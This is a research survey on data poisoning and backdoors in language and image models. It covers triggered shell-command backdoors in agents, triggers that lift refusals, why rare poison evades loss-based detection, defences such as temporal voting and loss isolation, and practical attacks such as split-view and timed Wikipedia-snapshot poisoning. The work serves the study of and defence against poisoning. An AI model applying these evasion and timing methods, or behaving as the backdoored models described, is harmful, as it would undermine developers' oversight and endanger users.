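### A backdoor that emerges after fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues trained agents to write shell commands, and later clean training made the agents' backdoor much more visible. The attacker's command downloaded and ran a script from the attacker's website. The weaker trigger was a rare string of Japanese punctuation marks. The stronger trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur naturally on Anthropic's computers.

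The poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. All later training was clean and consisted of supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and then reinforcement learning on shell tasks with answers that a program could check. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts contained the attacker's command, averaged over three seeds.

| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
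|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 8.0 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 2.9 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 |
| File path | 4 billion | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 |

Supervised fine-tuning contained no poison, so it cannot have taught the model the attacker's command. Hu and colleagues attribute the jump to the test's chat format, which a freshly pretrained model has not learned, so it seldom produces any suitable command. Fine-tuning teaches it the format, and the association from pretraining then shows in its answers. DPO changed the success rate very little, and reinforcement learning lowered it slightly in most cases.

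The largest model's average of 30.2% after pretraining comes from three runs that ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. After supervised fine-tuning, all three were between 83.8% and 97.7%. A developer who tested the 1.3% model before fine-tuning would have found almost no sign of a backdoor, even with the right trigger.

With one attempt per prompt, the largest finished model gave the attacker's command 50.9% of the time for file paths and 1.8% of the time for the rare string. Models trained with the same pipeline but without poison never gave it.

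This backdoor survived far more clean fine-tuning than the one in Llama. The supervised stage used about 144,000 examples for five epochs, about 11,000 steps in all, whereas the Llama backdoor was almost gone after 100,000 examples. The most obvious difference is the dose. Going by the paper's figures for its smaller doses, 0.1% of the corpus is roughly 500,000 documents, spread over the whole of pretraining. The clean fine-tuning data also provided little training signal against a rule about file paths that it never mentioned.

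How the documents presented the rule mattered at least as much as the number of parameters. The results in the table come from documents that state the rule in ordinary prose, such as a changelog or a forum answer. Hu and colleagues also tried documents that imitate a chat in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. With these, the largest finished model succeeded on only 3.2% of prompts for file paths and 0.0% for the rare string. They suggest that clean chats can easily overwrite a habit of responding in a certain way, but that a belief about what a path requires persists because nothing in the chats contradicts it. They did not test this explanation separately.

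Only the smallest dose, 250 poisoned documents, left no detectable backdoor after post-training. In five runs covering all three model sizes, no finished agent produced the attacker's command. With 2,500 documents, a faint backdoor remained in the finished 4-billion-parameter agent, which ran the command on 1.4% of prompts. These were all single runs, but they suggest that 250 documents are too few for this behaviour, at least after full post-training.

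Because the poisoned documents were at random positions, these experiments do not show whether early or late ones contributed more to the result. Many developers now end pretraining with a phase that gives more weight to high-quality data, and Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how well poison persists through this phase.

### Poison in more than one stage

An attacker may be able to poison a later stage as well. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained chat models to refuse harmful requests but comply after a trigger phrase. When 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) were poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time after supervised fine-tuning. DPO on clean data then reduced the success rate to almost zero.

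The table shows the results of poisoning both training stages of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The first column gives the share of refusal examples, and the second gives the share of preference pairs.

| Poison in supervised fine-tuning | Poison in DPO | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that splitting a fixed amount of poison between the two stages works better than putting it all in one. But the two percentages refer to datasets of different kinds and sizes, so equal totals do not mean equal numbers of poisoned examples. A safer conclusion is that late poison has more effect. Of the three successful attacks, the one in the last row has the largest total percentage but the least poison in DPO, and it was the least effective.

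Stronger evidence that clean training does not remove all of the poison's effect comes from a different second stage, in which the developer trains a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then uses reinforcement learning to make the chat model score well on it. Poisoning 2% of the refusals in the first stage or 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect alone. Together they produced a strong backdoor in the larger models, although the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, resisted it. The early poison must have left a trace that the success rate did not reveal but the later poison could build on. Similarly, 20 examples at the start of the Llama fine-tuning left a trace that 20 at the end could not create.

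When Sanderson and colleagues put a clean DPO stage between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned reward model, the backdoor from fine-tuning mostly did not return. But a backdoor planted during DPO, just before the final stage, reinforcement learning, was still clearly visible late in that stage.

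## Why rare poisoning can look like ordinary training

A developer looking for poison can watch the loss curve, test the finished model on ordinary inputs, or examine the loss on individual training examples. Making the poison rarer hides it almost completely from the loss curve. Rarity matters much less for ordinary tests, because many poisoned models pass them even when most batches contained poison. Individual poisoned examples can still stand out however rare they are, but the developer has to find them among a growing number of harmless examples that also look odd.

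### One document in two million tokens

Souly and colleagues trained their largest models on 260 billion tokens, with 250 poisoned documents of about 1,680 tokens each spread throughout. With batches of 2 million tokens, close to Pythia's 2.1 million, the run would take 130,000 steps. A poisoned document would appear about once every 520 steps and make up 0.084% of its batch.

Researchers usually measure a language model's loss in nats per token. One extra nat means the model gave the correct token a probability about 2.7 times lower. If the poisoned document has a loss 10 nats per token higher than ordinary text, each of its tokens is about 22,000 times less probable. The loss of the whole batch rises by 0.00084 × 10, or 0.0084. Averaged over the run, the rise is about 0.000016.

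A loss of ten nats per token is roughly right for gibberish. If a text consists of random tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000, no model can get its average loss below ln 200,000, or about 12.2 nats per token, while the loss on ordinary text might be 2 or 3.

Clean batches also differ in loss, because code, poetry and legal text are not equally predictable. If the average loss of a passage has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats (an assumed figure), the average loss of a batch of 1,000 passages has a standard deviation of 0.5/√1,000, or about 0.016 nats. The poisoned batch is then half a standard deviation above the average. About 30% of clean batches, or some 39,000 in the run, would have a loss at least that high.

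The curve contains evidence of the poison, but a developer can't use it without knowing which 250 steps were poisoned. Averaging the losses from those steps would reduce the standard error to about 0.001. The rise of 0.0084 would then be more than eight standard errors, far too large to be chance.

The height of a loss spike depends on how much poison is in the batch, so spacing poisoned batches further apart does not hide it. In the densest batches of the Pythia spacing experiment, half the examples were poisoned and each poisoned example contained 300 tokens of German, so German made up about 7% of the batch. If the loss on German is 2 nats higher per token, the batch loss rises by 0.15, or nine standard deviations. Poisoning every fifth batch instead of every batch produces fewer spikes of the same height, at least until the model learns to expect German after the trigger. With 10% of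 the examples poisoned, the rise is only 0.03, or about two standard deviations.

A single odd passage is also harder to notice in a larger batch. In a batch of B passages, it changes the average loss by an amount proportional to 1/B, while the ordinary variation shrinks only as 1/√B. In a batch of 32, the same gibberish document would raise the loss by about 0.26, or three standard deviations.

Poison that reaches every batch in equal amounts produces no spikes. Bordt and Pawelczyk spread their gibberish poison evenly over pretraining at 0.01% of the data. If each poisoned token added 10 extra nats, the average loss would rise by a constant 0.001, and a developer without a clean run for comparison would have no reason to think the curve was too high. Even much heavier poisoning can leave the general shape of the curve intact, as in the iris recognition experiment, where the loss kept falling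 after a single poisoning round had altered a fifth of the images.

### Alarms that count high losses

In *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks* (2017), Yang, Wu and colleagues proposed an alarm of the kind that Liu and colleagues describe. The training program counts each high loss as a warning and checks accuracy after a set number of warnings. If the accuracy is normal, the program resets the count to zero. The method adds little computation because training already computes the loss and the accuracy check runs only occasionally.

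In a test on handwritten digits, the lowest loss from a poisoned image was clearly higher than the highest loss from a normal one. The test favoured an alarm based on loss because the attacker designed each image to ruin the model's accuracy, and the researchers fed in poisoned images one at a time. Averaging the losses over a large batch could have removed the gap.

Rare poison can go undetected even if the program checks every example separately. Suppose the program tests the model's accuracy only after more than 100 warnings, and only poisoned documents cause warnings. With one poisoned document every 520 steps, the program first tests accuracy after about 52,500 steps, and 250 poisoned documents trigger only two tests in the whole run. If the attacker has planted a backdoor, accuracy on ordinary data will be normal both times, and the program will reset its warning count.

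Clean data would also cause warnings, so a better alarm might compare the number of warnings with the number expected from clean data. If 1% of clean steps produce a warning, 24,000 steps produce about 240, with a standard deviation of about 16. Poisoned documents would add about 46, an excess of about three standard deviations. But this works only if the developer knows the clean rate to well within 0.2 percentage points, and that rate changes as the model learns. If 10% of clean steps produced a warning, the excess would take about 240,000 steps to reach three standard deviations, which is longer than the run.

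### Comparing whole runs

A developer might compare the final loss of a suspect model with that of models trained on clean data. The difficulty is that two clean runs also end at slightly different losses. A standard formula gives the number of runs needed in each group:

runs per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)²

Here s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If s is 0.01 nats and d is 0.002 nats, both assumed for illustration, the comparison needs about 390 clean runs and 390 poisoned ones, which is impractical when each run pretrains a large language model. Detecting a difference of 0.01 nats would take about 16 of each.

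Researchers who add the poison themselves should be able to remove much of the variation by using the same initial parameters and the same order of clean data in both groups, as Koilakos and colleagues did with their DNA models. A developer who suspects a dataset usually can't do this because they have no clean version of it. If they had one, they could compare the two files directly.

### How clean loss depends on the poisoning rate

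The difference in final loss may be far smaller than 0.002. Halder and colleagues prove a square law that works as in the one-parameter model. The poison shifts the model in proportion to the poisoning rate, and the extra loss on clean data grows with the square of that shift, so reducing the poisoning rate by a factor of 10 reduces the extra loss by a factor of 100.

The proof requires the clean and poisoned losses to be smooth, with no kinks or jumps near the minimum. Training must settle at the lowest point of the mixed loss, and the clean loss must curve upwards in every direction around its own minimum. The loss on clean test data must also have its minimum in the same place as the loss on clean training data.

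If the last condition fails, the test loss has a slight slope at the model's weights, and the slope changes the loss in proportion to the distance moved. For example, with a slope of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, a move of 0.01 uphill adds 0.001 to the loss from the slope and only 0.00005 from the curvature. The same move downhill would lower the test loss. A slope also remains when a training run stops before reaching the minimum, as most language model runs do.

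Poison can eventually move the model a long way along flat directions, but only slowly, so the damage depends on when training stops. Halder and colleagues estimated the curvatures of a language model with 168 million parameters, after adjusting for how the optimiser scales its steps. The share of directions with curvature below a small threshold was roughly proportional to the cube root of that threshold, so a threshold eight times lower would still include about half as many directions. They argue that this long tail of flat directions could produce powers that are not whole numbers, but their argument relies on an approximate model of training that they have not proved for real networks.

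The measurements come from models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, trained on clean text plus chats in which a trigger led to gibberish or French. The exponent started near 1, then fell towards 0 during training in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones. A developer therefore can't measure the exponent once and use it to predict the damage in another model, or even later in the same run.

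A simpler, exactly solvable model shows how scarce data can make small amounts of poison more harmful. The model is a linear regression in which a few examples have extreme values, and training caps those values at the level that minimises the damage. Plentiful clean examples for every feature dilute the poison, but when each feature has only a few, one poisoned example can ruin the estimate for that feature while leaving most others unaffected. For one setting of how common extreme values are, damage scales with the amount of poison (an exponent of 1) when data is plentiful, and with its square root (an exponent of 0.5) when data is scarce. Halving the poison then reduces the damage by 50% with plentiful data and 29% with scarce data, compared with 75% under the square law.

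Suppose poisoning 1% of the data raised the clean loss by 0.01 nats. The table extrapolates from this hypothetical case to the 0.00016% of tokens in the 250 documents.

| Exponent | Rise in clean loss from 250 documents |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.0000000003 |
| 1 | about 0.0000016 |
| 0.5 | about 0.00013 |

Detecting even the last figure would take nearly 100,000 runs per group, assuming a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs. Halder and colleagues warn that their power law may not hold at very small rates, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Still, the clean loss seems useless for detecting 250 poisoned documents.

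### Ordinary tests of the finished model

Souly and colleagues compared the original Pythia with the copy trained on five fully poisoned batches near the end of its run. They used eight standard benchmarks, including tests of science questions, logic and common sense. On a scale from 0 to 1, the poisoned copy's scores differed from the original's by between −0.010 and +0.006, with the largest change on LogiQA, a logic test. The researchers' LogiQA score for the unpoisoned model differed from the published one by 0.015, so differences in how the benchmark was run affected the score more than the poison did.

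The poisoning of this model would have been easier to detect during training. German made up about 15% of each poisoned batch. At 2 extra nats per token, that would raise the loss by nearly 0.3, or 18 of the standard deviations assumed above. A developer who saw only the finished model would not have seen those five steps.

Clean accuracy did not change. Souly and colleagues also measured near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts containing a phrase similar to the trigger on which the model stayed in English. It fell somewhat during poisoning because the model also switched to German after some of these phrases. During the clean training that followed, near-trigger accuracy quickly recovered to almost 100%, while the backdoor faded only slowly.

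Souly and colleagues point out that this favours an attacker who poisons early, because later clean training makes the backdoor more precise and therefore harder to find. The persistence experiments showed that this clean training also weakens the backdoor somewhat. Developers may therefore benefit from testing copies saved at different points in training as well as the final model. Searching with unusual phrases is more likely to find the backdoor while the model still responds to approximate triggers, though the developer would need to guess a phrase fairly close to the real one.

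Poison can pass ordinary tests even when it is common. *MetaPoison* describes an attack that makes a classifier label a particular photograph of a bird as a dog. The attacker slightly changes some of the dog photographs in the training set and leaves their labels correct. The experiment trained 72 networks for 200 epochs on each of three versions of CIFAR-10, with 0%, 0.5% and 5% of the images poisoned. With 125 images per batch, about 47% of batches contained at least one poisoned image at the 0.5% rate, and over 99% did at the 5% rate.

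Training accuracy rose equally fast at all three levels, and validation accuracy settled at about 80% in every group. The paper concludes that nobody could detect the poison from these curves. That is a little too strong, because the curves were compared by eye. By the formula above, 72 runs per group would usually reveal a difference of about half the standard deviation between runs. The conclusion does hold for a developer with a single run.

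The loss on the chosen bird clearly separated the groups. *MetaPoison* measures this loss with a value that is positive when the network classifies the bird correctly and negative when it calls the bird a dog. The value ended at about +12 without poison, around 0 with 0.5% poisoned and about −6 with 5%. The poison therefore had a large and steady effect on this one photograph, but only the attacker knew to check it.

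*Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes another attack, in which the attacker adds faint noise to the training images. A network trained on them should classify clean images normally but change its answer after a very small change to the input, a weakness that developers often don't test for. The attacker creates this weakness by increasing the curvature of the loss with respect to the pixels, whereas the curvature discussed so far was with respect to the parameters.

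On TinyImageNet, a ResNet-18 had 72% accuracy with or without the poison. By one measure, poisoning reduced the smallest change that made it misclassify an image from 0.28% to 0.09%, relative to the size of the image's pixel values. On CIFAR-10, however, poisoning lowered a VGG-16's accuracy from 89% to 75%. Any developer with a clean baseline would notice that drop, although He and colleagues describe the accuracy of clean and poisoned models as almost the same. With random noise added to the test images, the clean network scored 80% and the poisoned one 45%.

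The attack assumes access to the whole training set, and the experiments do not show how well it works when only a small share of the images contains the noise. The results are better evidence that ordinary accuracy can fail to reveal serious damage than that rare poisoning can cause it.

### When repetition exposes the poison

Repeated poison can be easy to recognise from the loss on each example. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested nine backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, with 10% of the images poisoned. In every case, the loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on clean ones, and for six of the attacks it was almost zero after two epochs. A network can learn to associate a patch with class 0 far more quickly than it can learn what an aeroplane looks like.

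For the BadNets attack, the loss on poisoned images fell fastest at a 10% poisoning rate, more slowly at 5%, and slowest at 1%. This is probably because higher rates give more exposures. Over two epochs, 5,000 poisoned images give 10,000 exposures, while 500 give 1,000. If a backdoor needs a fixed number of exposures, cutting the poisoning rate to a tenth means the network needs ten times as many epochs to learn it, but it still learns the clean images about as quickly. After roughly 20 epochs, many clean images also have a low loss, so it becomes hard to tell them from poisoned images by loss.

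Picking the images with the lowest loss is therefore a poor way to find poisoned ones. On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the images poisoned by BadNets, only 26% of the lowest-loss images at epoch 20 were poisoned. A random selection would have contained about 10%.

Li and colleagues improved this by reversing the direction of learning, during the first 20 epochs, for any image whose loss dropped below 0.5. This kept the loss on clean images near 0.5, but the loss on poisoned images still dropped far below it. One likely reason is that an example with almost no loss also has almost no gradient, so the reversal hardly affects it. With this change, the 1% of images with the lowest loss were all poisoned. After isolating these images, the program trained the network normally for 60 epochs, then spent the last 20 raising the loss on them so that the network unlearned the link between the trigger and the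 target class.

The table gives the attack success rate for six attacks. In each case, the program isolated 1% of the training set, or 500 images.

| Attack | 1% poisoned, no defence | 1% poisoned, with defence | 10% poisoned, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.5% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Trojan | 97.1% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| Blend | 99.5% | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| Dynamic | 99.9% | 13.4% | 18.5% |
| SIG | 62.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
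| CL | 54.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The defence worked at least as well against the rarer poison, even though the loss on that poison falls more slowly. When 1% of the dataset is poisoned, the 500 isolated images could include all of the poison, whereas at 10% at least 4,500 poisoned images stay in the training set and the network keeps learning the backdoor from them. Even 1% is not very rare, because the network sees 500 poisoned images in each epoch, which adds up to 10,000 exposures in the first 20 epochs. Li and colleagues note that the Trojan and Dynamic attacks can succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. If 50 images are poisoned and the program isolates 500, at least 450 of the isolated images are clean, and the network will unlearn those too.

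Later defences try to separate poisoned examples from clean ones more carefully. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists three of them, including one that divides the data adaptively and one that reduces false positives in stages. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) explains that a fixed loss threshold is not enough because, after training, some clean examples have losses as low as the poisoned ones. Its method keeps the half of the data with the lowest loss, makes the network unlearn the other half, and then selects again. Each round increases the share of poisoned examples in the selected set.

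Very rare poison is still a problem for at least one recent defense. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a separate branch to the network to absorb the backdoor, so the main part does not learn it. The branch absorbs the backdoor faster when more of the data is poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 1%, it also absorbs some of what the network should learn from clean images, which lowers accuracy.

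### High loss, low loss and false alarms

A poisoned example can have an unusually high loss at first and an unusually low one later, so a filter that looks for only one of these will miss the example at the other stage. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a filter that removes high-loss examples, using a language model already trained on the poisoned data for two epochs. The attacker had hidden the poison in training data offered as a way to improve benchmark scores.

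The paper reports the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example has a higher loss than a randomly chosen clean one. A filter no better than chance would score 0.5. The probabilities for the three datasets were 0.029, 0.000 and 0.000. The poisoned examples nearly always had the lower loss, so the filter, which looked for high losses, missed them. A filter for low losses would have ranked them almost perfectly. As in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, repetition made the poison easy to detect by its low loss.

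Pretraining usually gives a developer only one loss for each document, because the model sees it once. Gibberish would have a high loss every time, since training can't make random tokens predictable. Documents that switch to German would probably have a high loss at first, with later ones having a lower loss as the model learns the backdoor. Documents like those of Hu and colleagues, which state a false rule in ordinary prose, might never have an unusual loss. Developers can recompute a document's loss with other saved copies of the model and look for changes, much as Memorization Discrepancy compares a model's answers with those of an older copy.

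Very rare poison is hard to detect mainly because filters raise so many false alarms. If documents average 1,000 tokens, a corpus of 260 billion tokens contains 260 million documents. A filter that flags the 0.1% with the highest loss picks out 260,000. Even if these include all 250 poisoned documents, only about one flagged document in 1,000 is poisoned. Souly and colleagues also note that searching for improbable text would raise many false alarms, because ordinary data contain many anomalies.

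However, a developer may not need to know which flagged documents are poisoned. Discarding all 260,000 would remove 0.1% of the corpus, although some of the discarded text might be rare and useful. The gibberish attack succeeded with 250 documents and failed with 100, so a filter that caught only 150 of the 250 might stop it. An attacker who expected such a filter could publish more documents or write less conspicuous ones.

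## Defending by date: limits on when and for how long an attacker can act

A defence that tolerates a fixed number of poisoned examples fails once the attacker adds more. This is often easy, since someone who can post one document on the web can usually post a thousand. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, proposed limiting attacks by time instead. Their defence can withstand any number of poisoned examples, even whole months of them, as long as the attack began recently enough or was short enough.

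### Earliness and duration

Each training example needs a date, which is when it first became available to the developer. The earliness of an attack is the time from its first poisoned example to the end of data collection. Its duration is the time from its first poisoned example to its last. Both counts include the first and last periods, so if an attacker poisons data in March, April and June, and collection ends in December, the earliness is ten months and the duration is four. Removing a clean example also counts as poisoning.

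Wang and Feizi assume that attackers cannot forge dates, so no poisoned example can have a date from before the attack began or after it ended. The attacker can still choose when to post, and can delay a genuine example by blocking it and resubmitting it later. The assumption suits a company that logs when its users create their data, or a news site that dates its own articles.

### A vote among monthly models

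In the defence called temporal aggregation, the developer trains a new model each period on only the latest data and keeps the older models. The most recent models then vote on every input. If each model trains on a single month, poison from March can affect only the March model.

Suppose 25 such models vote on whether a headline belongs to politics or travel, and politics wins 18 to 7. An attack confined to five consecutive months controls at most five votes. Even if the attacker switches five votes from politics to travel, politics still wins 13 to 12. This holds no matter how many headlines the attacker poisons in those months.

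An attack lasting six months could reverse the result only if all six affected models had voted for politics. The seven travel votes can be spread so evenly that no seven consecutive months contain more than five politics votes, which makes the answer safe against any seven-month attack. The developer has all the votes, so they can calculate how long an attack the answer to each input can withstand.

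Training each model on several months of data weakens the protection against attacks of limited duration. With n months per model, an attack lasting d months can affect d + n − 1 models. If n is 3, a five-month attack can affect seven models, and the vote of 18 to 7 guarantees safety only against attacks of up to three months. The protection based on earliness does not weaken, because an attack that began five months before data collection ended can affect only the last five models, whatever n is.

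The guarantee also applies to attacks that may already have happened. A developer who suspects the data are poisoned can infer from a vote of 18 to 7 that clean data would have given the same answer, as long as the attack lasted no more than five months.

### Results on news headlines

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 headlines from the news site HuffPost, covering 71 months and 41 categories. They simulated a developer who updates the system monthly and classifies each month's headlines using only earlier data. Testing began after the first 36 months and covered 91,329 headlines. Each monthly model was a linear classifier using features from RoBERTa, a pretrained language network that stayed fixed.

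They measured the robust fraction, which is the share of headlines that the vote classifies correctly and would provably still classify correctly under any attack within the time limit. They report that 24 one-month models protect a "sizable share" of headlines against attacks with an earliness of up to 8 to 11 months, or a duration of up to 6 to 9 months. No guarantee from 24 votes can extend beyond 12 months, because a longer attack could control a majority.

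The paper describes the loss of clean accuracy as minimal. The baseline, a single model trained on the latest month, had an accuracy of 54.09%. The robust fraction cannot exceed the vote's clean accuracy, so nearly half the headlines had no protection because the system got them wrong even without poisoning.

Losses may also be larger than the average on fast-changing subjects. The table shows the accuracy of single models trained on different amounts of recent data.

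| Category | Latest month | Latest 6 months | Latest 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54.09% | 53.47% | 53.15% |
| World news | 59.00% | 36.79% | 25.56% |
| Politics | 62.13% | 55.36% | 53.96% |
| Travel | 52.30% | 59.46% | 62.26% |
| College | 42.30% | 51.68% | 57.28% |

Older data improved results on travel and college but made them much worse on world news. A vote that includes models up to two years old could well have the same problem. A developer who wants protection against longer attacks must include even older models.

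The method requires little computation. The developer trains one small classifier a month, and RoBERTa processes each headline only once for all 24 votes. But the theorem does not cover poison in RoBERTa's own pretraining data, which could affect every vote at once because the classifiers all share RoBERTa. The method would be much harder to apply to large language models, because the developer would have to pretrain a separate model on each period's text.

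### One poisoned headline every month

The guarantee based on duration offers no protection against an attacker who poisons one headline a month for 24 months, because the attack has the longest possible duration, even though it alters only about 0.04% of the data. The same guarantee can cover an attacker who replaces all the data for six months, or about 16,000 headlines.

Duration overstates the danger of some long attacks. If each model trains on one month of data and an attacker poisons only the first and last of 24 months, the duration is 24 months but only two votes are at risk. With one-month models, the vote of 18 to 7 is safe against poison in any five months, consecutive or not, and so against any five poisoned examples. Wang and Feizi note that their method also protects against a limited number of poisoned examples when each model covers a short time, but poison in every month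 exceeds this limit too.

The monthly attack might still fail. The theorem assumes that a single poisoned headline gives the attacker complete control of that month's model, even though each model learned from about 2,700 headlines on average. Wang and Feizi calculated their guarantees from models trained on clean data and did not carry out any attacks.

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single example can plant a backdoor in a linear classifier without significantly affecting its performance on clean data. The attacker chooses a random direction in the space of inputs, which is likely to be nearly perpendicular to every clean example, and places one very large poisoned example in that direction. Adding a multiple of that example to any input then triggers the backdoor. In the paper's experiments,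 the trigger worked on every test input.

Their proof does not carry over easily to headlines. For a month of 2,700 examples with 768 features each, and the regularisation setting from their experiments, their formula requires a poisoned example whose feature vector is roughly 400 times as long as the longest clean one. Wang and Feizi normalise the features, which would probably rule this out. The formula is a worst case, and on some datasets the poisoned vector was no longer than the longest clean one. But the attacker in those experiments set the input numbers directly, whereas a headline writer has to find words that produce the right features.

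An attack on one chosen headline may be easier. Peinemann and colleagues cite an earlier attack that used one poisoned example to change the answer on one chosen input, and it succeeded 100% of the time in transfer learning. The news models also use transfer learning, since each adds a small classifier to a pretrained network. The attacker would have to know the target headline months in advance, which is realistic if they plan to publish it themselves.

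Some headlines are probably more vulnerable than others. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if even the most efficient learner needs m clean examples to classify an input correctly, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/m poisoned examples in a dataset of N. With 2,700 headlines, the limit is about 27 if m is 100 and about 3 if m is 1,000. These figures ignore an unknown constant factor. The conjecture gives only an upper limit on safety, so smaller attacks might also succeed.

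The outcome then depends on how often one example changes a month's vote. To reverse a vote of 18 to 7, the attacker must change at least six of the 18 votes. If the months are independent, the chances are:

| Chance of changing each vote | Chance of reversing 18 to 7 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 33% | 59% |
| 50% | 95% |

A vote of 13 to 12 is much easier to reverse because only one vote has to change. Even a 10% chance of changing each month's vote gives the attacker a 75% chance of reversing the result. One poisoned headline a month would therefore probably change some close results, but it would rarely reverse a clear majority unless each headline was quite effective. Researchers could easily test this directly by adding a mislabelled copy of a chosen headline to each month's data, retraining the classifiers and counting the changed votes.

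Even without a guarantee, training a separate model on each month's data means that an attacker who spreads poisoning over time needs more poisoned examples. Suppose a model needs 50 poisoned examples to learn a backdoor, regardless of how much clean data it has. If one model trains on all 25 months, two examples a month are enough. If each month has its own model, the attacker needs 50 in each of 13 months to be sure of a majority, or 650 in total.

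### Attacks that never end

A limit on the rate of poisoning can protect against an attack of any length. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each new example in a data stream has a fixed probability ε of being poisoned. The attacker can see the model's whole history and adapt each poisoned example to it. The paper derives an upper limit on the average harm over an unlimited time.

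The simplest case is a running estimate of an average, θ, which moves a fraction η of the way towards each new value z:

new θ = (1 − η)θ + ηz

If the poisoning rate is ε and poisoned values can lie at most a distance D from the true average, the estimate's long-run average error is at most εD, however long the attack continues. With ε = 1% and D = 10, that bound is 0.1. This guarantee requires limits on both the poisoning rate and how extreme each poisoned example can be. Bose and colleagues worked out usable bounds only for estimating averages and for linear classifiers with two classes.

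Wang and Feizi's attacker poisons stored datasets without reacting to the model during training. The guarantee from the vote also covers an attacker who adapts within the time limit, because it holds whatever the poisoned months contain. Adapting doesn't increase the number of votes the attacker controls.

### When the dates are wrong

Web data often have misleading dates. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured how well language models predicted each monthly version of Wikipedia pages. The RedPajama models had trained on a Wikipedia copy from March 2023 but predicted versions from 2019 best. Cheng and colleagues found that new web crawls contain a lot of old text and that duplicate removal misses many near-copies.

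A defence that relies on crawl dates can overestimate how long an attack lasted, because crawlers may collect the same page more than once. If an attacker posts poisoned pages only in January, but crawlers collect copies in January, May and September, the attack appears to last nine months and can affect three monthly models. Crawl dates are more reliable for earliness, because a crawler cannot collect a page before the attacker posts it. Wang and Feizi suggest using the date on which the developer first saw an example, but that requires recognising later near-copies.

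Poisoned data can also carry a date earlier than the attack. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and developers download the images later. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes "split-view poisoning", in which an attacker buys expired domains from such a list and puts new images at the old addresses. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million images, for no more than $60. A developer who dated the images by the original list would date the poison to before the attack.

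A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file's exact contents, can reveal such changes, but checking hashes also rejects images that someone has merely resized or compressed. Of 2.9 million images still online from a 2018 dataset, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

### Poison timed to a snapshot

An attacker who knows when a developer will collect the data may need to keep poisoned text online for only a few minutes. Many language model datasets take Wikipedia's text from official snapshots. Editors usually reverse vandalism quickly, but if a snapshot copies a page before they do, the poisoned version stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues call this "frontrunning poisoning".

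When they studied it, English Wikipedia made snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs copied the pages in a fixed order over nearly a day. An attacker could therefore predict when a program would reach a page:

predicted time = start of this snapshot + (time of the last copy − start of the last snapshot)

If the snapshot process copied a page nine hours into its last run, it would probably copy that page about nine hours into the next. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour on average. About 32% of reversals took longer than that.

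A malicious Wikipedia edit fails if it is made after the page is copied into the snapshot, or if an editor reverts it before then. Given both limits, an attacker could poison an estimated 6.5% of English Wikipedia pages. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, partly because smaller Wikipedias have more predictable snapshots.

These figures are based on past edits, and no pages were changed to produce them. The estimates use conservative assumptions about timing and assume only one attempt per page, but they don't account for bans or limits on editing, so poisoning 6.5% of the encyclopedia is unrealistic. At a 6.5% success rate, placing 250 poisoned pages in a snapshot would take about 3,800 edits, though an attacker could choose pages that few people watch.

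A short-lived edit can still produce repeated exposures. The Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia, includes the March 2020 Wikipedia snapshot three times, according to Cheng and colleagues. Any model trained on the Pile would have been exposed to a poisoned page in that snapshot three times in each pass through the data.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two countermeasures. The first is to copy pages in random order over a longer time. If vandalism takes an average of 2.5 hours to detect, copying pages in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of them from a single edit. The second is to hold each snapshot for a while and apply corrections from trusted editors before release. Extending this delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither method stops edits that look correct to human readers, and both work less well in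 languages with few moderators.

Wikimedia ended its mid-month snapshots in January 2026 and began replacing some of the old files with a new, more stable export, according to *Publish Dumps 2* (2026), an entry in its public task tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator. The old system still produces the main file of articles. Monthly snapshots give attackers fewer opportunities, but their timing is no less predictable.

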